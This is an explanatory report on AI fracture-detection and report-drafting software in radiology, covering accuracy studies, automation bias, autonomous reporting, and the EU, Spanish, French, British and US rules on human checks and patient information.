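If the software draws a box on an image of a wrist, but the radiologist disagrees and signs a report describing a normal wrist, the hospital can keep or delete the marked copy of the image.

Keeping a copy of the AI result helps with audits, since nobody can calculate how often the software and the radiologists disagree without both results. It also helps with teaching, because if a CT scan later shows a fracture, a trainee can check what the software had marked. If the patient complains, the copy shows what the doctor had in view. Running the software again might not, because the hospital may have installed a newer version since. According to the Royal College's draft, AI platforms hold images temporarily and then delete them, so the hospital's copy may be the only one.

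The main argument against keeping the AI-marked copy of the images is that it could confuse surgeons. Trauma surgeons rarely go back to the formal report after a follow-up visit, so a surgeon who sees a red box on the images could act on a finding that the radiologist had already rejected. Doctors may also worry about being sued, since a stored box around a fracture they missed would be straightforward evidence against them. But the copy could also help a radiologist, for instance by showing that the software had missed the same fracture.

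Professional advice conflicts on storing AI results. Brady's statement favours storing them with the radiologist's feedback. The American College of Radiology advises against permanently storing outputs that no qualified user has incorporated, which would seem to exclude most rejected boxes. It otherwise leaves retention and deletion to each hospital's policy, and notes that some US states may require the report to mention the AI output.

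Hospitals could store the AI's output separately from the patient's images. At Northwestern, a monitoring database records every draft, whether the radiologist used it, the final report and the time it took. Auditors can study disagreements between the draft and the final report there, where surgeons never come across them by accident. But storing the output separately would probably not keep it out of a court case.

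The software's output is also of limited use unless the hospital records what the radiologist did with it. In Budapest, one extra field for "seen and rejected" would have shown whether the radiologists had dismissed the software's correct flags or never opened them. There were about seven unreported flags a day, so the extra work would have been small.

### Reports drafted by AI

Some AI-assisted reports contain no pre-diagnosis. *Informe radiológico estructurado asistido por modelos de lenguaje en residentes de Radiología* (García-Hidalgo, Consentino Hernández and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at a hospital in Murcia, Spain, in which four radiology residents wrote 240 reports with a language model and 240 without. The model arranged the residents' own text into standard sections. It did not analyse the images or add findings, so the residents kept control of the diagnosis as long as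 they checked that the rearranged text had the same meaning.

A *vision-language model* produces the findings as well. It joins a network that analyses images to one that generates text. The Northwestern model is small enough to describe in full. The program first places the new images in the right half of a square of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and an earlier examination in the left half. An image encoder divides the square into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, 4,096 in all, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A text decoder receives these numbers along with a prompt that contains the type of examination, the reason for it, the time since the earlier one and the radiologist's name. It then generates the report in small pieces of text, each roughly a word. If $I$ stands for the image features, $C$ for the prompt and $w_1, \dots, w_n$ for the pieces, the probability of a whole report is

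$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n \mid I, C) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, I, C)$$

Every piece therefore depends on the preceding text as well as the image. After "no acute", "fracture" is a likely next word in almost any bone report, whatever the X-ray shows. Fine detail can also be lost when the images are entered, because all the views of a wrist have to fit into half of the square.

Such a model can generate fluent text with little connection to the image. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) tested five models on emergency patients. Its examples of invented or unclear text include comparison statements in drafts from MAIRA-2, a Microsoft research model, and medical information inferred by another model, MedGemma. Models may learn to produce comparisons because they are common in real reports. Futurism's *America's Largest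 Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI* describes a more extreme case from Stanford research that had not yet been peer reviewed. Models did well on chest X-ray tests without receiving any images, and explained supposed findings in detail.

### Linking sentences to the image

A draft is easier to check if each sentence points to a place on the X-ray. El Español's *Inteligencia artificial contra el error humano* reports that researchers in Alicante and at Microsoft built PadChest-GR, a collection of 4,555 chest X-rays, for this purpose. The team used language models to split the original Spanish reports into single findings and translate them into English. Radiologists then linked each finding to its location, with a double check and an arbiter for disagreements. MAIRA-2 can produce the same kind of link. If its draft mentions a nodule, the radiologist sees the marked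 area next to the sentence and can accept or delete the sentence straight away.

Linking each sentence in the draft to a box on the image makes false alarms easier to catch. It helps much less with omissions, because a finding missing from the draft has no sentence or box to check. Like a heatmap, the link comes from the same model that may have made the error, so a box around a normal rib edge can match the words "rib fracture" when both are wrong.

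### The Mosaic and Cognita system

The largest current use of AI-drafted reports seems to be in the United States. Mosaic Clinical Technologies belongs to Radiology Partners, whose network includes more than 4,000 radiologists. Models from its laboratory, Cognita, analyse the whole examination, an earlier examination and the clinical context, then list observations that the radiologist can confirm, edit or reject. Other software turns the confirmed findings into a report. The product is investigational and not for sale in the United States, so radiologists use it under a research protocol. By 22 October 2026, it had drafted nearly 8 million reports.

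All the published results come from the company itself, in a November 2026 announcement. Its researchers compared AI drafts with 237,905 earlier reports that radiologists had written without AI. For X-rays of bones, joints and the abdomen, 3.7% of the drafts had a clinically significant error, compared with 6.5% of the radiologists' reports. The models also scored 45.8% on "enhanced detection" of suspicious bone lesions. This measure exceeds 100% for some CT findings, so it can't be the share of all lesions detected. It presumably means that for every 100 lesions in the radiologists' reports, the models found about 46 more that expert reviewers confirmed.

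The reviewers only looked at cases in which the draft, the original report or both contained a finding, so lesions that both missed went undetected, as in Kettering. The error rates also compare the software with radiologists working alone, whereas patients receive a report that a radiologist has signed after seeing a draft. If 3.7% of drafts contain a significant error, a radiologist who signs 200 of them in a day has to catch about seven. To detect over-reliance, Mosaic monitors how often its radiologists keep or change drafted findings, but the announcement includes no figures.

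Radiologists who had read at least 50 drafted examinations became 31% more efficient on X-rays, according to the company. Radiologists who disliked the system may have stopped using it before reaching 50, which would inflate the average.

### How much radiologists edit, and what they save

The Northwestern study is the most detailed account of editing in routine care. It is independent of any manufacturer, though the hospital evaluated a model it had built. The researchers measured editing with the *word error rate*, the number of words that radiologists replaced, added or deleted, divided by the length of the draft. The median was 0.31 for chest X-rays and 0.63 for all other X-rays. In a 50-word draft, those rates would mean about 16 changed words for a chest X-ray and 31 for a knee X-ray. Some changes were probably stylistic, but the difference suggests that drafts for bones and joints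 need more work.

Drafts reduced the average time per report from 189 to 160 seconds, a saving of 15.5%. The margin of error for the time saved runs from about 8 to 51 seconds. Only 2,189 of the 11,980 drafted reports were for anything other than chest X-rays. Abboud, one of the study's co-authors, told Mint that his time fell from 75 seconds to about 45. His relative saving was much larger than the average, so one enthusiastic user's experience is a poor guide to what a department will gain.

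*NV-Reason-CT* (2026), written by the developers of a CT model, reports that the time radiologists said they needed to read a scan and prepare the report fell from 26 to 13 minutes. CT reports are longer, so a draft saves more typing. The paper describes its results as preliminary impressions and leaves accuracy and safety to later studies.

Making few edits to an AI draft does not necessarily save much time. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) tested drafts outside radiology, on 24 cases of long-term illness. Doctors changed only about 8% of the content but did not feel they had saved significant time, because they still had to check all of it. If a radiologist makes equally few edits but reports saving a lot of time, the drafting tool may be excellent or the radiologist may have stopped checking, and the editing rate doesn't show which.

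### Whether errors in drafts survive

No published study of routine work seems to have counted the errors in draft reports and then checked how many remained in the signed reports. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), a pilot study, comes closest. Readers worked with simulated drafts, some containing deliberate errors, and the researchers concluded that accuracy did not suffer. But they compared 30 drafted reports with 29 written from a normal template, so they could only have detected a very large difference.

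At Northwestern, colleagues reviewed 400 reports that had started as drafts and 400 that had not, without knowing which were which, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Radiologists later corrected 17 of the 11,980 drafted reports, compared with 16 of the same number written without drafts. With so few corrections, the true correction rate with drafts could be anywhere from about half to twice the rate without them, and these figures leave out any errors that nobody noticed.

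In another part of that study, the researchers used the drafts to search for unexpected collapsed lungs, without showing the alerts to doctors. The system missed nine of the 33 cases urgent enough for the radiologist to notify the clinical team. The radiologists had described eight of those nine as small, suspected or uncertain, but the drafts stated that there was no significant collapse. A radiologist who was already unsure might have accepted that wording and signed the report.

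Well-written text plausibly makes automation bias worse than a red box does, because it sounds more certain than the underlying analysis. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly. One test would be to give radiologists the same wrong finding as a box, as a sentence and as a sentence linked to a box, and compare how often they accept it.

It is not yet clear that unedited AI drafts are as accurate as radiologists' reports, though the gap can be small. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a large chest X-ray study in which reviewers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. They judged that findings were missing from 18.5% and 17.8% of the reports, respectively.

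### Reports with no radiologist

In Europe, some software already issues reports by itself. In March 2022, ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received the CE mark that a medical device needs for sale in the European Union (AuntMinnie, *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*). It analyses adult chest X-rays and writes and signs off the reports for those it classes as normal (Sectra, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*). All other X-rays go to a radiologist. In September 2026, the company Vara obtained a certificate for automatic reports on normal screening mammograms (Blake, 2026, *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*).

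These products address a real problem, since there are too few radiologists and they spend much of their time on normal studies. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a British collection of 82,761 chest X-ray reports, of which 37,048 (45%) were normal. In a Finnish study of 10,000 chest X-rays, ChestLink had a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4% and missed no critical findings, according to a press release from Oxipit (2022). If it released 36.4% of the normal images in the British collection, radiologists would have about 16% fewer chest X-rays to report. The software is designed to be cautious, and most normal studies still go to a radiologist.

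Mitchell Katz, the head of New York's public hospitals, argued that AI could already replace many radiologists if regulation allowed it, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026). The radiologist Mohammed Suhail responded that AI-only readings would immediately harm and kill patients, Futurism reported. Neither claim can be settled in general, because the risk depends on which images the software reads alone and how often it misreads them.

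No product seems to be cleared to report bone X-rays on its own. Oxipit added bone and joint X-rays to its range in 2026 but describes that software as support for radiologists. Under current British radiation rules, fracture software can't replace human interpretation, according to NICE's *Committee papers*. Morton reports that the Munich researchers who compared three fracture products also concluded that hospitals should use them to supplement human readers.

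The nearest bone equivalent is in *Retrospective Evaluation of an AI System to Classify Negative Musculoskeletal Trauma Radiographs*, a preprint on 2,962 examinations from more than 1,000 sites. The software identified examinations that it classified as negative with very high confidence. The aim was to let those patients go home. The table shows the results, reconstructed from the published figures.

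| | Very confident negative | All other results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury present | 21 | 1,005 | 1,026 |
| No injury | 797 | 1,139 | 1,936 |
| Total | 818 | 2,144 | 2,962 |

The preprint gives the miss rate as 2.0%, which is 21 of the 1,026 injured patients. Those 21 misses are about 1 in 39 of the 818 very confident negative results. A hospital with 100 similar examinations a day would release about 28 of them without a radiologist and miss an injury in roughly five patients a week.

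The researchers found that most of the 21 misses would have had no clinical consequence if someone had made the correct diagnosis at routine follow-up the next day. This supports sending patients home before a radiologist reports the X-ray, as the Norwegian hospitals do, but not removing the radiologist, who may make that next-day diagnosis. In Nijmegen, radiologists found about two-thirds of the fractures that emergency doctors had missed. If nobody reads the released images, doctors find those fractures only when the patient returns in pain.

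Faster reporting may also be possible without giving up the second reading. SimonMed (2026) reports that after it introduced AI sorting, the average wait for a report on X-rays with a fracture fell from about two days to under eight hours. These are the company's own figures. The wait for X-rays without a fracture also fell, and since reordering a queue can't shorten every wait, something else must have contributed, perhaps more staff or faster reading.

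A hospital that let software report bone X-rays alone would need people to check a random sample. Blake reports that Vara has built a system to track its software's outputs against set accuracy thresholds. However, people cannot detect a missed lesion from the outputs alone. At the error rate in the preprint, re-reading 100 released bone X-rays would uncover two or three missed injuries. If the software missed one in a thousand, the same check would usually find none, and the hospital would have to re-read several thousand images to learn whether the rate had doubled.

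Sampling would also have to cover abnormalities outside the software's scope. The preprint concerns injuries, so a tumour in an unbroken thigh bone could count as a correct negative result, and no radiologist would open the image.

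## What the law requires of the human check

European radiation protection law makes a health professional responsible for evaluating the result of every medical X-ray, whether or not software has analysed it. This rule predates today's fracture software. The EU's AI Act will add duties that directly address the human check, including awareness of automation bias, but most of them will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. The EU, Great Britain and the United States all seem to lack a general rule that a radiologist must check the image before anyone treats the patient.

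### Intended purpose and risk class

Manufacturers obtain the CE mark for fracture software under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (Regulation 2017/745). The manufacturer sets the device's *intended purpose*, which covers its use, users, patients and body regions. Article 2(12) bases this purpose on what the manufacturer states on the label and in the instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation.

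The CE mark covers the device only when hospitals use it for its intended purpose. The software in Ferrol, for example, accepts bone X-rays of patients aged two and over. If a hospital managed to run it on a baby's X-ray, the CE mark would not show whether the result was reliable.

The regulation also sorts devices into risk classes, from I (lowest) through IIa and IIb to III. Under Rule 11 in Annex VIII, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could lead to a serious deterioration in health or to surgery, and in class III if they could lead to death or irreversible deterioration in health.

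Manufacturers have generally placed fracture software in class IIa. There is an argument for class IIb, because a hip fracture that the software misses may shift and then need a bigger operation. In both classes, an independent body has to assess the manufacturer before the product goes on sale, and the class determines how strict that assessment is. The software's intended purpose determines who may use it and for what.

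The regulation mostly governs manufacturers. It does not forbid a doctor to use a device outside its intended purpose for a single patient, and leaves that question largely to national law and professional rules. But under Article 16, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market takes on the manufacturer's obligations. If the instructions describe the software as a support for doctors, but a hospital has a protocol for nurses to send home every patient with a negative result, the protocol looks more like a new purpose than a doctor's one-off decision does. The hospital might then have to show that the software is safe for that use, which few hospitals could do.

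Under Article 5(5), a hospital can use software it builds itself without a CE mark, but only if, among other conditions, no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs at an appropriate level of performance. Several fracture products are on sale, so a European hospital would find this hard to argue for ordinary limb X-rays. It might have a better case for babies, because some of these products exclude them.

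### Clinical responsibility for the X-ray

The rules on doctors come from a different law, directive 2013/59/Euratom, which protects people against radiation. Its chapter *Medical Exposures* requires every medical exposure to take place under the clinical responsibility of a practitioner, meaning a doctor, dentist or other health professional whom national law entitles to take that responsibility. The directive's definition of this responsibility includes deciding that the X-ray is justified, "clinical evaluation of the outcome" and cooperating with other staff (EUR-Lex, 2014).

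The directive requires an evaluation of the image as well as a safe dose. X-rays carry a small risk, and the patient gets no benefit in return if nobody interprets the image. The directive leaves member states to decide how soon the evaluation must happen and whether a radiologist has to do it.

### What Spain adds

Spain put the directive into national law with *Real Decreto 601/2019*, published in its official gazette (BOE, 2019). Article 10 makes an authorised health professional responsible for evaluating the results of each exposure. These professionals include medical specialists, dentists and podiatrists within their own fields, and nurses whose work involves medical exposures, within the limits of their profession.

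Article 11.2 is narrower and makes the radiology specialist responsible for issuing the final report in radiology units. Dentists and podiatrists have the same responsibility in their own fields. The report must state the abnormal findings and possible diagnoses, and recommend further examinations where needed. So for an ordinary wrist X-ray taken in a hospital's radiology department, Spanish law reserves the final report for a radiologist.

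This supports most of the Aragón health department's statement, which Aragón Digital reported, that the radiologist alone is responsible for the definitive diagnosis. However, the statement goes further than the decree in three ways:

- The decree gives the radiologist the final *report*, which lists "possible diagnoses". It does not make the radiologist the only person responsible for the patient's diagnosis, and an emergency doctor who sends the patient home still makes a medical decision of their own.
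- The decree does not mention AI. A radiologist who never opens the software's output, reads the X-ray and signs the report has complied with it. Validating the pre-diagnosis is something the health department promises, and the 2019 decree does not require it.
- The decree has no deadline for the report and no rule that it must precede treatment. If the patient with the swollen wrist goes home on Friday night and the radiologist reports her X-ray on Tuesday, nobody has broken this decree.

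Two of its other provisions could still help. Article 13.6 requires staff to have extra training, with the supplier involved, before the clinical use of new equipment or a new technique. It is unclear whether this covers fracture software, because the article is among the rules on radiation protection and the software does not change the dose. Article 15.4 requires the health authority to ensure regular clinical audits, which the decree defines as a review of procedures and results against approved standards. Auditors could check how long patients wait for a final report and how often that report changes their treatment.

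The health authority also monitors compliance, and breaches can lead to administrative penalties. In Aragón, this authority is presumably the regional government. Because that government also runs the public hospitals and chose the software, an outside auditor would be more convincing.

Spain's new draft decree on quality in diagnostic radiology, Ministerio de Sanidad's *Proyecto de Real Decreto por el que se establecen los criterios* (2026), would again make the specialist responsible for the final report. It adds that the specialist interprets the results and enters them in the patient's record. Its articles do not mention AI either. The decree was still a draft in March 2026, when Spain's nuclear safety council listed it on the agenda in *Reunión del Consejo de 18 de marzo de 2026* (CSN, 2026).

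Two parts of the draft could still affect fracture software. Each hospital with a radiology unit would need a quality and safety committee to approve new equipment, techniques and protocols. If fracture software counted as one of these, the committee, which would include radiologists, would have to approve it and could ask for a local test first. Hospitals would also have to keep patients' clinical information for at least 30 years. The draft does not specify whether this includes a red box that the radiologist rejected, so the dispute over storing such marks remains unresolved.

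### Whether software may report alone

A CE mark allows a company to sell a product that writes reports by itself, such as ChestLink for chest X-rays. The Euratom directive and national law still govern whether a hospital may send out those reports without a radiologist.

The best argument for autonomous reports is that a practitioner can be responsible for an evaluation without carrying it out in person. They could choose well-tested software, set the conditions for its use, check samples and answer for the results. Supporters could also point out that practitioners may delegate the "practical aspects" of an X-ray, and that the Spanish decree lists image processing among them.

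But the text fits this reading poorly. The directive lets a practitioner delegate practical aspects only to "individuals" entitled to perform them, which means people. The Spanish decree lists the clinical evaluation separately from the practical aspects and makes the professional responsible for it in each exposure. It also lists "image processing" beside tasks such as calibrating equipment and preparing contrast agents, so the term more plausibly means producing a usable image than deciding whether a bone is broken.

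The case against autonomous reports is even stronger in Spain, where Article 11.2 requires a radiologist to issue the report. A hospital that released reports on "normal" bone X-rays without a radiologist would probably breach the decree, even if the software were more accurate than its radiologists. Other member states may word their rules differently, and a court could read the directive more loosely, but the CE mark does not prove that autonomous reporting is legal throughout the EU.

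### The AI Act's rules on oversight

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) puts its strictest duties on *high-risk* systems. Under Article 6(1), AI software that is itself a medical device is high-risk if device law requires an independent body to assess it. Class IIa and IIb devices need this assessment, so fracture software in either class is high-risk.

Article 14 covers human oversight. It is mainly a duty on the manufacturer, who has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

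- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is going wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system.

The last two requirements are easy to satisfy when the software draws boxes on a copy of the X-ray, because the doctor can disregard the copy. The requirement on automation bias is harder. The article requires the design to let people *remain aware* of the tendency, but in experiments, doctors who knew that a system was unreliable still followed its wrong advice. A manufacturer could print a warning on every result and argue that it had complied. The article does not require a particular reading order, a limit on how often doctors follow wrong results, or a check by a second doctor. It requires confirmation by two people for some systems that identify people by their faces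 or other physical features, but not for systems that read medical images.

Article 26 covers the hospital, which the Act calls a *deployer*. The hospital must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

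For bone X-rays, the hardest part will be deciding who should oversee the software. A hospital could name its radiologists, who are clearly competent. But if they read the X-ray days later, they are not overseeing the software when its output influences treatment. If the hospital names the emergency staff instead, it has to show that they have the competence and authority to overrule the software late at night. The Act does not explicitly require the check to come before treatment. But Article 14 aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, and a check that always happens after the patient has gone home does this only partly.

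Article 26 might also affect the pace of work. A radiologist who has to read sixty studies an hour may have the training and authority to reject a result but not the time. The duty to give the people overseeing the AI "necessary support" could include a manageable workload, although the Act sets no workload limit and a hospital could dispute this interpretation.

### What applies now and what the EU postponed

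The EU changed the timetable in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (EUR-Lex, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case. The regulation's stated reasons for the changes include late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

According to the law firm CMS, the high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The original date for regulated products was 2 August 2027, according to FEDIL, the Luxembourg business federation, so hospitals and manufacturers gained a year. FEDIL's table lists human oversight only beside the standalone systems, but Article 14 applies to all high-risk systems.

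The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but its main rules on checking fracture software do not yet apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Omnibus left the general date in place, except for provisions with their own dates.

Article 4, on staff competence, already applies. From February 2025, it required manufacturers and hospitals to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". The Omnibus weakened this duty because, according to EUR-Lex, it did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones. Manufacturers and hospitals now have to take measures to *support the development* of AI literacy.

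Article 4 covers more people than the future rule on oversight, because it includes everyone who operates or uses the system on the hospital's behalf. In Kolding and Vejle, that would include the trauma nurses and medical students. But it requires less than that rule does. An annual online lesson about AI in general might satisfy Article 4 even if it left out that the staff's fracture software often misses breaks in the small bones of the foot.

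| Duty under the AI Act | Who has it | When it applies to fracture software |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | Manufacturer and hospital | Now |
| Design the software for human oversight (Article 14) | Manufacturer | From 2 August 2028 |
| Assign competent people, follow the instructions, monitor use (Article 26) | Hospital | From 2 August 2028 |
| Tell people that a high-risk system helps make decisions about them (Article 26(11)) | Hospital | Only if the software also counts as a standalone high-risk system, possibly from 2 December 2027 |

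The last row depends on what the software does with its results. Annex III of the Act, the list of standalone high-risk uses, includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Software that moves a study up the radiologist's list sorts images, so it probably falls outside this category. Software that helps decide which patients leave the emergency department and which wait for a doctor, as in Vestre Viken's hospitals in Norway, comes closer to sorting patients. Aragón Digital mentions triage of tests as one of the tool's uses, which sounds more like sorting images.

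The Omnibus only partly resolves the overlap for products that belong to both groups. Under recital 18, the manufacturer should follow the assessment procedure in device law. The recital doesn't mention the hospital's duty to inform patients or which of the two dates applies to it. A cautious hospital that uses fracture software to decide which patients go home could plan for December 2027.

Some of the rules may also not apply to software already in use. The 2024 version of the AI Act exempts most high-risk systems put on the market before the rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even without such a change. It is not clear whether a public hospital counts as a public authority here, or whether an update to a fracture detector is a significant change. A product that Aragón installed in 2025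 could therefore become subject to these duties later than one that a hospital buys in 2029.

### Possible changes for medical devices

The AI Act divides product laws into two groups, Sections A and B of its Annex I. Products in Section A must meet the Act's high-risk rules directly. For products in Section B, the EU intends to write similar requirements into each product's own law. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B to avoid overlapping rules. Medical devices remain in Section A, according to recital 17 of the Omnibus.

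In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B as well, as part of a wider reform of device law. According to Recital 27 of the Omnibus, the product laws in Section B will in time include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. If the EU adopts the proposal, manufacturers would therefore still have to design their software for human oversight, as Article 14 requires. But the hospital's duty to assign competent people to that oversight comes from Article 26, so it could disappear unless lawmakers put it in another law.

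The reform would also revise Rule 11, which could put some software in a lower risk class. A device that no longer needs an independent assessment would also no longer be high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act.

The Commission has another way to reduce the duties even if medical devices stay in Section A. Recital 5 of the Omnibus describes a power to limit individual AI Act requirements where product law already protects people equally well. The Act's risk management requirements are likely candidates, because device law already has detailed rules on the subject. Device law has far fewer rules on how a hospital organises oversight, so it would be harder to argue that Article 26 is redundant.

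### When confirmation does not count as a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Discharging a patient is a decision, although marking a box on an image is not one in itself. Sending a patient home with an untreated fracture would probably qualify as significant.

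A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person clicks to approve it. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, revised in 2018, require meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. If a person routinely applies automated results without any real influence on them, the decision still counts as solely automated.

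The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A patient could try to use the court's reasoning against a hospital whose staff nearly always follow the software. The situations differ in important ways, though, since a doctor can examine the patient and look at the X-ray, while a bank clerk may have little besides the score.

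For bone X-rays, the outcome would depend on who makes the decision and what they look at:

| What happens | Probably a solely automated decision? |
|---|---|
| An emergency doctor examines the patient, reads the X-ray and agrees with the negative result | No |
| An emergency doctor reads only the word "negative" and discharges the patient | Possibly, if the doctor considers nothing else |
| A protocol sends patients with a negative result home, and no one looks at the individual case | Yes |
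| The same protocol, but a radiologist reads the X-ray two days later | Probably yes for the discharge, and no for the final report |

In the last row, a radiologist's careful check cannot make Friday's discharge a human decision, because the patient has already gone home.

At Vestre Viken, patients with a negative result go home by default, which may be close to the third and fourth rows of the table. Norway is not in the EU but applies the GDPR. The decision is human if a doctor considers each patient before leaving this default in place; otherwise, Article 22 could apply.

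A patient or data protection authority would find it difficult to prove that a radiologist merely confirmed the AI's results, because a high agreement rate is not enough. They would need other evidence, such as viewing times.

Article 22 allows a hospital to use health data for an automated decision if the patient explicitly consents, or if a law that serves a substantial public interest permits it, provided the hospital also protects the patient's rights. The hospital would then have to tell the patient that the decision is automated and give meaningful information about how it works. Where the hospital relies on consent, the patient can also demand that a person review the decision. Asking for valid consent would be awkward in an emergency department at night, when a patient in pain may feel that refusing means a longer wait.

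### France's duty to inform patients

French law has a more direct rule on informing patients. Article L4001-3 of the public health code, introduced by the bioethics law of August 2021, applies to medical devices whose algorithms were trained on large amounts of data, such as fracture software. A health professional who decides to use such a device for prevention, diagnosis or treatment must make sure the patient knows about it and, where relevant, is told the resulting interpretation.

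The law also gives professionals access to the patient data used in the analysis and to the results. It requires designers to ensure that users can understand how the device works. It does not require the patient's consent, so a patient cannot use this article to insist on an X-ray without software.

The law is worded as if a professional decides to use the software for each patient. In many hospitals, the software runs automatically on every bone X-ray, and the only real decision was to buy it. The emergency doctor who opens the result probably has to make sure the patient knows the software was used, though the hospital could help with a sentence in the appointment letter or a notice in the X-ray room. A notice alone may not be enough if the software's interpretation affects the patient's treatment.

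The most useful thing to tell an injured patient is often that no radiologist has read the X-ray yet, but the French article does not require anyone to say so. A doctor could comply by telling the patient only that AI had analysed the image, and the patient could go home believing that the final check had been done.

### Great Britain

Britain's radiation rules come from the same Euratom directive. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017, usually called IR(ME)R, require the employer to ensure that someone records a clinical evaluation of each exposure. They define evaluation as interpreting the outcome and its implications. Software alone therefore does not fulfil the duty, as NICE also concluded.

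Under IR(ME)R, the employer's written procedures determine who may do this task, whereas the Spanish decree reserves it to a radiologist. Those procedures can include reporting radiographers and emergency doctors with suitable training, so an emergency doctor's note about the X-ray can be the evaluation that the law requires. The regulations do not require a second reading and set no deadline. This flexibility means that the legal check can happen earlier than in Spain, but also that someone less experienced may do it.

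The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees the software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which follow older EU rules. The intended purpose is decisive here too. Britain also accepts products with an EU CE mark for now. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor how their devices perform after sale, which could help reveal fractures that software misses in routine use. The MHRA checks products and manufacturers but does not decide which hospital doctor reads the image.

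Britain has its own version of the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". This writes into law an idea that the EU's data protection authorities set out in guidance, so a British hospital could not rely on a token confirmation either.

### The United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classifies imaging software by what it does. One category is for detection software, which marks places for the doctor to look at, and another is for software that helps diagnose lesions suspicious for cancer. A third is for triage software, which may only notify doctors or reorder studies and may not mark the original image. All three categories are in class II, the middle of three risk classes.

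Fracture software usually belongs to a fourth category, which combines detection and diagnosis (21 CFR 892.2090). Elbahi and colleagues trace this category to OsteoDetect, a program for wrist fractures that the FDA authorised in 2018 through a route for new types of device. That authorisation allowed later products such as BoneView to use the simpler 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

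The FDA's definition of this category includes the human check. The software is meant to inform the clinician's decisions, not to replace a complete review of the image or clinical judgement. A program that reported bone X-rays by itself would not fit this definition, so its manufacturer would probably need a new category or a full approval, with evidence that the software is safe when no one reads the image.

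The FDA's device category limits what a company may sell, but the FDA does not regulate how doctors practise. A doctor may generally use an authorised device in other ways for an individual patient. The category also does not prevent a doctor from accepting every box the software draws without checking it.

The FDA still regulates fracture-detection software. In January 2026, it revised its guidance to leave more decision-support software unregulated, but the 2016 law that created this exemption does not extend it to software that analyses medical images. Separate guidance, finalised in December 2024, describes how manufacturers can get advance approval for planned updates. A hospital's fracture detector could then change without a new FDA review each time, which makes it more important for the hospital to know which version it is using.

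Federal rules for hospitals in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, require the radiologist or other practitioner who interprets an image to sign the report (42 CFR 482.26). A radiologist has to interpret only those examinations that the hospital's medical staff believe need a radiologist's specialised knowledge. This can allow an emergency doctor to interpret a simple X-ray, as in Britain. The rules set no general deadline for completing the report before treatment.

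Some states have added rules about AI. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review all records created with it, in line with the state medical board's standards, and to tell patients about its use. Another Texas law, in force since January 2026, requires health care providers to disclose the use of AI no later than the day of treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. Most patients with a suspected fracture come through an emergency department, so the emergency exception may often apply to them.

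California's law AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to messages about a patient's clinical information that a health facility produces with generative AI. These messages must carry a notice that AI wrote them, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. The law would cover an automatic text telling a patient that the wrist is not broken, if a language model wrote it, but not a red box on an X-ray. It gives clinics an incentive to have a licensed professional read the text, but includes no check on how carefully they read it.

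### The rules side by side

The table shows the general rules for a bone X-ray in a hospital. "No general rule" in the third column means that the radiation, device and AI laws described above set no deadline. Professional standards or a hospital's own procedures may still require an earlier check.

| Jurisdiction | Who must check the image | Must the check come before treatment? | Must the patient know about the AI? |
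|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | A practitioner with clinical responsibility; from August 2028, hospitals must also assign competent people to oversee the software | No general rule | Only in some cases, such as a solely automated decision |
| Spain | A radiologist issues the final report in radiology units; dentists and podiatrists do so in their own fields | No general rule | No separate duty in the 2019 decree; EU rules apply |
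| France | A practitioner with clinical responsibility, as in the rest of the EU | No general rule | Yes, the professional who decides to use it has to make sure of this |
| Great Britain | Anyone whom the employer's procedures entitle to evaluate the image | No general rule | No general duty specific to AI; yes for a significant decision without meaningful human involvement |
| United States | The radiologist or other practitioner who interprets the image and signs the report | No general federal rule | No general federal duty; yes in Texas |

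## Who is liable when a validated report is wrong

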